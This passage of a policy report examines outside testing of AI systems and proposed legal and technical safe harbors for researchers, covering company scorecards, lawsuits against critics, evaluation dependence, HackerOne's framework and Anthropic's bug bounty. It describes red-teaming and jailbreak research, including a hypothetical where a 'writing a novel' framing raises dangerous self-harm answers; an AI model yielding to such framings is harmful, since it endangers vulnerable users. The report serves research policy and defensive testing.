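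FoloToy, which makes the bear, stopped selling its products and began a safety audit. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy soon resumed sales, saying it had strengthened its safeguards.

This response was much faster and more public than the response to most of the findings in the Belfer Center's study. Any parent can easily understand a story about a named toy that talks to children about sex, and FoloToy had Christmas sales to lose. A company may face less pressure when a flaw is harder to explain and customers can't easily return the product. OpenAI's response also dealt with one customer and did not settle how the same model would behave in another company's toy.

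### Grading the companies

Scorecards compare companies' practices across the industry. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave the graders evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, risk assessment and whistleblowing. Three indicators directly concern outside testing: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, external tests before release and bounties for finding flaws.

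Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. A company can therefore earn credit for working with testers it invites, regardless of how it treats uninvited ones.

The grades depend heavily on judgment. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute published only the averages. It also sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to discuss them, but answering the survey is also one of the indicators, and reviewers had less information about the companies that didn't answer. Fifth-placed Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 out of 4.3,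 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87.

Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A reader who disagrees with the statement might reasonably rank the companies differently.

Most indicators stay the same between editions, so the index can show changes over time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither change shows that companies respond to their grades. Over a longer period, the four highest-ranked companies all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, despite the prospect of criticism in the index.

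### What the Center for Democracy and Technology wants from assessment

By September 2026 several leading AI companies were calling for outside assessment of their models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, welcomed the interest but doubted that testing would achieve much by itself. In CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Miranda Bogen and two colleagues agreed that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But they warned that it is notoriously hard to build a test that measures what its designers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

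Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, listed what else assessment needs in an interview covered by Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*:

- standards for measurement;
- a way to tell the relevant people outside the company when a system fails a check;
- a requirement to fix what the assessors find;
- a clear division of responsibilities.

The third would help most with the problem the Belfer Center identified, because a company can currently receive an alarming report and do nothing. The first is a long way off. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) described AI assurance, the work of checking systems and vouching for them, as fragmented and largely ad hoc in *Going pro?*.

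Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT also warns about capture, in which assessors come to serve the industry they are supposed to check, and about "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

CDT fears that assessors will neglect harms to civil rights and civil liberties, because most of the industry's proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In one study of such harms, Bogen and other researchers bought job adverts on Facebook and gave each the same target audience. Facebook showed the adverts for lumber jobs to an audience about 90% male and 72% white. An assessor checking whether a model gives help with weapons would have no reason to run such a test. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' reports and found thin coverage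 of social harms, which suggests that CDT's concern is justified.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) gives a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools as its main example of a badly designed requirement. Employers must publish an audit that compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, for instance, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law doesn't require employers to change anything, however low the ratio. CDT says the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behavior.

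Few employers seem to have published audits. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits for 18. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how they searched through footers, menus and downloadable files, and points out that ordinary job-seekers would probably have even more trouble finding audits. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find, 116 in total. A large part of the problem is that employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it.

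A law that requires assessment of only a few risks can leave much of the testing to people who weren't invited to do it. The only person testing a hiring chatbot for discrimination may be someone using an ordinary account.

### X's lawsuit against a critic

Groups that criticize a platform may be sued. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that tracks hate speech and misinformation online, reported that antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech had increased on X after Elon Musk bought the company. X sued CCDH in July 2023, accusing it of improperly accessing X's data and running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertising it said it had lost.

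The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* in March 2024. Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and it sought compensation for the harm the published reports had done to its business. It had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer did not allow X to seek compensation for that harm through its terms-of-service claim. He also rejected a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because the losses X described were not the kind of technological harm the law covers.

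CCDH got much of the case thrown out under California's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP is a lawsuit meant to silence someone who speaks about a public issue. The law lets the target ask a judge to strike such claims early and make the other side pay the target's legal costs.

In a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Gurakar described the ruling as a win for researchers' and journalists' right to criticise social media companies. It is a narrower win for testers. The contract claim failed because of the damages X wanted, so a company might still sue over smaller costs caused by the testing itself. The group X sued needed lawyers for almost eight months to win the ruling, and X then appealed.

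Until October 2025, defendants in the federal courts that cover California could appeal immediately if a judge refused to strike out a case under the state's anti-SLAPP law. The Ninth Circuit has since removed that right (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*). A small group that loses at that stage may now have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court reviews the judge's refusal.

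CCDH survived and has since tested AI products. In 2025 its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm. They classified more than half of 1,200 answers as harmful. An organisation without CCDH's supporters and lawyers might have closed or moved to a different topic.

### Who controls an evaluation?

Legal risk is only one reason that some groups never test AI systems. Adan and colleagues studied another, which is that evaluators often depend on resources that other people control. Their framework, PAAI, is named after the four things it examines:

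- **Power** has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, and for how long.
- **Adequacy** means that a test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the system.
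- **Independence** is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without needing anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve African projects described in enough detail to study. Three researchers classified each one separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

| Arrangement | Who was in control | Projects | Example |
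|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the resources and at least part of the design | 4 | Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Barcelona study of AI and fetal ultrasound |
| Dependent innovation | Africans controlled the design but not the resources | 5 | Masakhane, an African research community, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in six African languages |
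| Constrained independence | Africans controlled the design and at least some of the resources | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant |

Projects that controlled only the design of their tests were at most partly independent. Masakhane chose and translated the questions for its Uhura test and published the results, but it relied on free credits from OpenAI, which could have stopped the work by ending its access. A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts would have removed part of that risk, but it wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to renew the credits.

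Independent evaluation doesn't always require more computing power. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Ten people from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting images, but the published account lists no role for them in the design or analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's own. This distinction makes sense when the company is being tested, since it has a reason to withdraw its help, but grants run out too. Several of the projects also weren't outside tests of commercial AI. Sunbird, for example, tested speech models that it had trained itself.

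### Three international tests

The researchers checked whether the pattern was limited to Africa by examining three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They recorded what each of the ten institutes did in each test, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third test.

The institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three tests. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of them. Canada is a rich country, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

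Kenya's role in designing the tests grew. In the second test, its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten fraud and phishing tasks. Only one other institute outside the leaders contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods.

This division of work mattered because the scoring was unreliable. In the third test, the language models that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, and in most categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were among those best able to notice bad scores in Kiswahili, but had little say over the scoring method. The records don't show that their limited role caused the errors, or whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger one. The published reports may also have left out some of what the two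 countries did.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should lead at least one part of a joint test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. Kenya's role in the third test did not fully meet any of these conditions.

### Does public testing give companies free labor?

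AI companies can afford to pay testers, so it may seem wrong for volunteers to do the work. If everyone who took part in the 2023 DEF CON event used a full 50-minute session, they gave eight developers almost 1,900 hours of testing. The companies could use the results to improve their products and cite the event as proof that they welcomed scrutiny. Unpaid work also favours people who can afford to do it and leaves out many of those whom AI systems serve worst.

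The reply to the free-labor objection is that whether work is exploitative depends on more than pay. PIRG's toy tests helped FoloToy find faults in its product, but PIRG chose the toys, wrote the questions and gave the findings to parents. A South African university team relied on volunteers to label tweets when it tested how well models recognise sentiment in five local languages. The team controlled the project and released the data publicly, so other researchers could build on the volunteers' work. The objection is much stronger when a company or a lead institute sets the tasks and keeps the results.

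Payment from the company could also come with the secrecy and approval rights found in many testing contracts. Money from elsewhere would avoid this, but members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research report that it is scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Its benefit to groups like Masakhane would depend on who could apply and how long the money lasted.

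## How would a safe harbor work?

Under the March 2024 proposal, an AI company would publicly promise not to sue researchers who follow its testing rules and not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The legal promise is fairly easy to write, and many companies already make a similar one to people who look for security holes. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher and an abuser may type the same prompts. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, has offered a standard legal promise for AI research since January 2026, but no leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting it.

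### The legal safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording that a company could publish. The company would promise not to threaten or take legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Including threats is important because a letter from a company's lawyers may stop a doctoral student, even if the company would have lost in court.

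The draft then makes four more specific commitments:

- The company won't sue researchers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around the technology that protects its services.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. Those laws concern access without permission, so a company that had given permission in writing would struggle to claim that it hadn't.
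- It waives any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research.
- If someone else takes the researcher to court, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

Because the waiver is limited, a researcher could ask a chatbot for hate speech to see whether it refuses, but couldn't post the answers as propaganda.

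Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" research, which normally means covering a researcher's losses. But if someone else sues the researcher, their draft only requires the company to make it known that the researcher was testing its system. If a film studio sued Reid Southen over pictures he got Midjourney to produce, Midjourney would have to make that statement, but Southen would still have to pay his own lawyer.

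### The technical safe harbor

A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, or limit how many prompts it can send until a large test becomes impractical. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research that follows its rules. It would also commit to the following:

- It won't limit research on the grounds that the research may be against its interests.
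- It will offer an access programme in which researchers' proposals get independent, transparent and timely review.
- It will offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers' accounts if it finds that it has penalised good-faith research.

"Reasonable efforts" is a weaker promise than the one about lawsuits, but probably a realistic one. A company has time to look into someone's research before suing them, whereas automated systems help decide which accounts to suspend and will sometimes make mistakes. The appeal and the duty to reinstate limit the damage.

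A company's commitment not to limit research that hurts it would also restrict its reasons for rejecting an appeal. Midjourney, for example, couldn't refuse to reopen an artist's account on the grounds that his findings might help people suing the company.

Neither safe harbor would give researchers free credits, early versions of a model or access to its inner workings. Longpre and colleagues see account protection as a precondition for wider participation in research that uses those things.

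### What researchers would owe in return

Both safe harbors would cover research into any behavior of the system, including everything the usage policy bans. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for a set period, usually 90 days, and delete any personal data that a flaw exposes. They could test only systems that the company has opened to testing, and would have to avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for other users.

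The company writes the detailed rules, so it could remove much of the protection it promised by making them narrow. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but the promise excludes "adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers. It therefore doesn't cover someone who asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for hate speech, however carefully they behave. Anthropic does invite people to report jailbreaks by email.

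The same policy bars researchers from revealing a flaw to anyone else until Anthropic gives them written notice. The company says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. That may be sincere, but a 90-day limit would let researchers know when the wait will end.

### Judging conduct instead of credentials

Under the proposal, protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are. Longpre and colleagues took this principle from *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which Alex Abdo and four co-authors wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in January 2022.

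In 2018 the institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and create test accounts. Facebook considered the idea for months, then refused, saying it couldn't distinguish good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones. The institute's 2022 paper proposed a law instead.

Its draft bill would rule out civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain kinds of information from social media platforms, such as public posts and adverts. Researchers would have to intend their project to inform the public about matters of public concern, and use the information only for that purpose. They would also have to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading users with test accounts and avoid placing a material burden on the platform.

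The law would protect anyone who met these conditions. Abdo and colleagues argued against limiting it to recognised researchers and journalists because people without formal credentials do a lot of useful work, and "journalist" is notoriously hard to define. They also argued that letting platforms or the government decide who qualifies would undermine the protection, and that a narrow legal definition might violate the First Amendment.

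Suppose two people use the same software to copy political adverts from Facebook. One publishes a study of who paid for the adverts, and the other sells the data to a marketing firm. Facebook might not be able to tell them apart while they collect the data. If it later sued them both, a court could look at what each had done and protect only the one who published the study.

Judging people afterwards leaves honest researchers with some uncertainty. Under the bill, they would have to decide for themselves whether a project qualified and, if the platform sued, show a court that it did.

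Unlike the bill, the AI proposal is voluntary, so it would protect researchers only at companies that chose to offer it. The proposal also includes a technical safe harbor, which the bill lacked. The bill would have protected researchers who got past platforms' technical barriers, but it let platforms keep those barriers and build new ones. This gap would matter more for AI, because testing a leading chatbot usually requires an account.

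The bill also didn't protect anyone who gave the information they had collected to a government body. That rule makes sense for data about social media users, whom a government might want to monitor. It would be a bad rule for someone who had found that a chatbot helps people make weapons and wanted to tell the government, and the AI proposal doesn't include it.

### Why "sole discretion" would defeat the promise

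Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbor is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Anthropic's policy reserves "final and sole discretion" on this point, as it did when they reviewed it in 2024.

A tester might follow every rule and then publish a finding that loses the company a large customer. If the company has sole discretion to judge good faith, it could decide that the research wasn't in good faith, and sue. It might never do so, but the tester couldn't count on that. The company has the strongest motive to decide against testers when it is angry, which is also when they most need the promise.

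Companies understandably want some discretion so that they don't have to protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. But they can exclude extortion with a specific rule, as Anthropic's policy already does. Anthropic also says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. It could make that presumption a firm promise and let someone else settle disputes.

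The company could still sue, in which case the researcher would use the published promise as a defence and the court would decide the dispute. Courts are too slow and expensive to deal with most account suspensions, so the technical safe harbor needs another way to settle disputes.

### Two ways to protect accounts

The first option is for a trusted institution, such as a university, government body or non-profit, to approve its own network of testers in advance. The company would give the institution access keys, codes that identify whose software is sending prompts, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse connected to its keys. Researchers have studied Meta's social media data under a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

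If institutions vouched for researchers, the company would not have to review every application and would find it harder to favour friendly researchers. This would work badly if the company chose only a few institutions or left out its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, should help choose the institutions. They want these to include non-profits and universities outside the United States.

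The other option is to review suspensions afterwards. The company would enforce its rules as usual, but a suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The company would publish its criteria and the outcomes. If it rejected every appeal from people who had studied copyright, for example, outsiders could see the pattern and pressure the company.

Longpre and colleagues also sketch a system that combines advance registration with appeals:

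1. Before testing, the researcher registers a plan with their name, institution, access key, timeline and any subjects that would break the usage policy.
2. If the company flags the account, it looks for a registered plan. It can suspend the account if there isn't one.
3. If there is a plan, the company checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts fit the plan and whether there is any evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules.
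4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it then contacts the institution or the researcher's supervisor to explain why.
5. The researcher can appeal, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

The requirement to belong to a recognised institution conflicts with the principle of judging conduct instead of credentials. Southen, an artist who helped write the proposal, has no institution and would fail this check unless one vouched for him. The company would also learn from registration which reporters were investigating it. One solution might be to let people file a dated plan with a non-profit, which would show it to the company only after a suspension.

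### An example: 200 prompts about self-harm

Suppose a university psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm more readily to people who say they are writing a novel. The psychologist writes 100 questions and sends each one twice, once on its own and once with a claim to be writing a novel. The chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10 of the plain questions and 40 of the ones with that claim. That evening the psychologist's account is suspended by the company, which can't easily tell from the prompts alone whether the user is a researcher, someone in danger or someone who wants to hurt another person.

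**With no protection,** the psychologist can ask the company to reconsider, but it has not committed to treating research differently. Any other projects that depend on the account stop too, and opening a second account would add to the legal risk. The psychologist could still publish the results, but the paper would be a written admission of breaking the company's rules.

**With legal protection only,** the psychologist can report the flaw, wait for the agreed period and publish without fear that the company will sue. But the account stays closed, so the psychologist can't repeat the test to see whether the gap between 10 and 40 was partly chance, or check whether a later fix works.

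**With technical protection only,** the psychologist appeals, citing a registered plan that names self-harm as the subject. The reviewer finds that the prompts match the plan, and the company restores the account. The psychologist repeats the test and gets similar results. Then the company's lawyers send a letter threatening to sue over the attempt to bypass its safeguards. This doesn't break the company's promise, which covered only the account.

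**With both protections,** the psychologist gets the account back, reports the flaw and retests the chatbot after the company tries to fix it. The psychologist can then compare the two sets of results in the published paper. The appeal may still have delayed the work by a month. The psychologist would have lost both protections if they had posted the successful prompts online on the first day, before the company could respond.

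Longpre and colleagues reported account suspensions but no lawsuits in their proposal, so protecting accounts would probably have helped more testers at the time than legal protection.

### HackerOne's version

HackerOne (2026) calls its version the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It is a standard text that HackerOne's customers can adopt for AI systems they own or control. HackerOne already had a similar text for ordinary security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which is on by default for new programmes. Companies have to opt in to the AI version, and those that do get a badge on their HackerOne page.

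| Question | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company sue? | No, and it can't threaten to | No |
| Do its terms of service still apply? | It waives those that forbid the research | It grants limited exemptions |
| What if someone else sues? | It makes the researcher's good faith known | It supports the researcher |
| Who decides what is good faith? | Not the company alone | The company and the researcher try to agree, then look to best practices and standards |
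| Can it withdraw protection from past research? | The draft has no clause on this | No |
| Does it protect accounts? | Yes, with appeals and reinstatement | The published guidance doesn't mention suspensions |

The rule on withdrawal is an improvement. Once the safe harbor covers a piece of research, the company can't remove the protection because of a later disagreement. If there is clear evidence of bad faith, the safe harbor never applied. A company can still leave the scheme, but it has to ask its contact at HackerOne to switch the setting off.

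The good-faith rule is better than sole discretion, but it leaves no one to settle disputes. Using best practices to settle them works reasonably well in computer security, where people have argued about those practices for decades. But AI researchers still disagree about basic matters, such as whether to warn a company before publishing, so both sides of a dispute could claim to be following best practice.

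Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which systems a company's programme covers. A company could presumably display the badge while leaving its main chatbot off the list of covered systems, so researchers would need to check the list too.

HackerOne sells AI testing services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to welcome testers. It also had a legal reason to offer its own framework. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the US Department of Justice's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had first pressed the department for guidance on AI.

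### Which AI companies have adopted it?

HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. The clearest evidence about a leading developer is a record of Anthropic's disclosure programme on HackerOne's site. The entry for 7 May 2026 shows the Gold Standard Safe Harbor switched on but the field for the AI version empty (Anthropic, 2026). The empty field doesn't prove that Anthropic refused the AI version, because the company was closing the programme and moving reports to a public bug bounty, where it could make a different choice.

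Anthropic's programme carried the Gold Standard label, but its own text protected only people who had acted in good faith "in our sole determination". This contradicts HackerOne's guidance that a company shouldn't judge good faith alone. A researcher in a dispute with Anthropic would have had to work out whether the Gold Standard text or Anthropic's own applied.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the framework. Both have preferred to choose their own testers. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through an application process, and some may work as few as five to ten hours a year.

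Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application, and it requires a non-disclosure agreement. It pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that reliably gets harmful biological information out of a model across a wide range of questions. Accepted testers get free access to a special version of the model, which they may use only for authorised red teaming. The program is far narrower than a safe harbor, but it shows a company can set up a separate channel for prompts it would normally forbid.

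*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests writing a legal safe harbor into contracts with outside evaluators who work inside a company. The contract would list the protected activities and state when protection ends. The safe harbor could make these evaluators less likely to soften their conclusions for fear of being sued, but it wouldn't help anyone the company hadn't invited.

### Would abusers pose as researchers?

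AI companies could refuse a safe harbor for the same reason Facebook gave in 2018. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent could claim to be testing whether the chatbot provides them, and anyone who loses an account for misuse could claim to have been doing research.

This is a weak objection to the legal safe harbor, because the company's promise not to sue covers only people who followed its rules. Calling oneself a researcher isn't enough, and the company could still sue an impostor who used a chatbot's answers to commit fraud. Abdo and colleagues point out that the law already makes this kind of distinction. US health privacy law, for example, allows research on very sensitive medical information, mostly with patients' consent but in some circumstances without it.

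The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor. A later decision can remove someone's legal protection, but they will still know how to make a nerve agent if they have already learned it. If the company believes a false research plan and leaves an account open for another week, the user may do harm before anyone reviews the case.

The proposal reduces this risk in several ways. The company can keep its filters on, so the chatbot could still refuse dangerous requests. The company can also suspend an account that has no registered plan, or whose plan doesn't resolve the company's concerns. An institution that has to answer for misuse also has a reason to check the people it approves. Longpre and colleagues think these checks would probably exclude the vast majority of malicious users, but they haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that the trade-off needs more study.

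The risk also depends on the subject. Someone posing as a researcher gains little from a collection of racially biased answers but might learn something dangerous from answers about weapons. It would be sensible for companies to review suspensions afterwards for most subjects and to require advance approval for the few in which a single answer could help someone cause great harm.

### What no company can promise

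A company can give up only its own right to sue. A film studio can still bring a copyright claim, and a person whose private data appears in a published flaw report can still complain about it. A model developer's promise also doesn't bind another company that has built an app on the model, so someone who tests the app may need permission from both.

A company also cannot grant immunity from criminal law, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. At most, it can decline to involve them. The code-hosting company GitHub, for example, promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. A company's statement that it authorised the research might also help a researcher accused of hacking, since the offence depends on a lack of authorisation. The statement would not be a defence if the output itself was illegal.

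Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce them may commit a crime if it does. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has no exemption for such tests, even by approved organisations. England and Wales gained a legal defence for this testing in 2026, and it also covers tests for intimate images of adults made without their consent. The defence is not yet in operation and will apply only to organisations authorised by the government.

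Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for US law, and other countries may have different rules about research. A company could also vary its protections by region, as social media platforms already do with their services. A tester in Nairobi couldn't assume that a promise written for California would protect them in a Kenyan court.

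## Would safe harbors change how researchers and companies behave?

Safe harbors would probably lead some researchers to run studies they now drop, especially those with no institution to defend them. Public promises could also settle what testers and companies expect of each other. In software security, the closest precedent, companies did come to accept outside testers, but it took decades, and safe harbors were one cause among several. Since 2024 some AI companies have opened new ways to report flaws, but most company policies still don't cover tests for harmful answers.

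### One researcher's decision

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the risks involved. The study is worth 10 points to the student. The student estimates a 20% chance that the company will suspend the account, which would mean losing 30 points because other projects depend on it, and a 1% chance of a lawsuit, which would mean losing 1,000.

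Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6 from suspension and 10 from a lawsuit. The total of 16 is more than the study is worth, so the student drops the study.

| Protection | Expected cost of suspension | Expected cost of lawsuit | Total | Decision on a study worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 16 | Drop it |
| Legal only | 6 | About 0 | About 6 | Run it |
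| Technical only | About 0 | 10 | About 10 | Could go either way |
| Both | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Run it |

Legal protection changes the student's decision only for studies worth between 6 and 16. The student would run a study worth 20 without it, and would still drop one worth 5 for fear of losing the account.

The student also has to believe the promise. If they see only an even chance that the company would keep its word after an embarrassing finding, the expected cost of a lawsuit falls to 5 instead of zero. The total is then 11, and the student still drops the study. A clause that gives the company sole discretion over who acted in good faith could be enough to deter the student, even if the company never uses it.

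The 1% chance of a lawsuit is the least certain number in the example, since Longpre and colleagues knew of no lawsuit by an AI company against a good-faith tester. If the student put the chance at 0.1%, the total cost would be 7 and the study would go ahead without any protection. A professor whose university would pay for a defence might put the cost of a lawsuit at 100 instead of 1,000, and reach the same total. A legal safe harbor therefore most helps people who are very afraid of being sued or have nobody to defend them.

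Fear also affects which study people choose. Suppose the student could test something milder, worth 6, with a 5% chance of suspension and no risk of a lawsuit. The expected loss is 1.5, so the net gain is 4.5. With legal protection only, the medical study has a net gain of 4, so the student would still pick the milder one. With both protections, the student would pick the medical study, because its net gain would be 10, compared with 6 for the milder one.

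### What a public promise adds

A company could save the student's study by saying in a private email that it has no objection. If it published a promise instead, everyone else would also learn what it will tolerate, and each researcher would know that the others could read it. According to Bicchieri, a norm depends on such expectations about what other people will do and what they think one should do.

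If a company's rules allow people to test for hate speech or dangerous medical advice, a supervisor has less reason to steer a student towards a safer topic. With a fixed waiting period, testers know when to notify the company and when they may publish. Rules about what to withhold, such as prompts that still work, would let them publish a result without worrying that colleagues will call it reckless.

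Newcomers often copy whoever went first. Suppose a newcomer guesses that the risk of suspension is 20%, and gives that guess the same weight as five past cases, one of which ended in a suspension. If ten more testers publish their work and keep their accounts, the newcomer counts one suspension in 15 cases. The estimated risk falls to about 7%, and the expected loss from suspension falls from 6 to 2. If the next tester loses their account instead, the estimate rises to two in six and the expected loss to 10. How a company treats the first few people who rely on its promise may therefore matter more than how the promise is worded.

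Companies also watch one another. In Bicchieri's model, a company that follows the norm tolerates testers as long as it trusts its rivals to do the same. Rivals can check a published promise, but one promise is unlikely to create that trust. According to Longpre and colleagues, the Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research, argued in 2023 that AI should eventually adopt the software industry's norms against retaliation. Google acknowledged in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the industry had not yet had a chance to form norms for flaws in generative AI.

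A narrow promise could discourage some testing more than no promise would. Because Anthropic's promise leaves out adversarial testing, a cautious researcher may conclude that such testing is unacceptable. If Anthropic had promised nothing, the researcher would have been less sure.

### How software security changed

In 2001, a group of Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted conference paper after legal threats under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Many large companies now pay outside researchers to look for security flaws in their products.

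Much of this change came from the researchers themselves. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how people in the late 1980s and 1990s shared flaws through mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued over whether to publish everything at once or to warn the company and publish after a delay. It became accepted good practice to warn the company first and to publish eventually. Papers describing attacks, once controversial, became normal at conferences. Some researchers also set their own limits to reduce their legal risk, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*.

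Paying researchers for the security flaws they reported also helped. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started the first bug bounty in 1995, and companies such as HackerOne later made a business of running bounties for others.

Many companies were slow to follow. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) had two academics and two independent researchers ask 75 consumer technology companies for permission to test a product. Two other researchers agreed to help but withdrew because they feared retribution from companies they worked with.

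The analysis left out companies that may never have received the request and those that insisted on a phone call, because the researchers had decided not to make calls. Of the remaining 53 companies, 15 gave permission. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Only two companies set no conditions, while four wanted editorial control over the published report. Companies with a disclosure policy agreed more often, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In a separate survey of more than 100 security researchers, almost a quarter said they had faced legal threats or action.

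### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, and if the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

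The policy also says that breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. This may help AI testers more than the part about research, which covers only security flaws. A student who breaks a chatbot's terms to test it for bias may not be doing security research, but the breach alone shouldn't lead to prosecution.

The Justice Department's charging policy on good-faith security research did little to start the change in attitudes. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting" such research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as making a longstanding informal position official, and links other parts of it to the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling.

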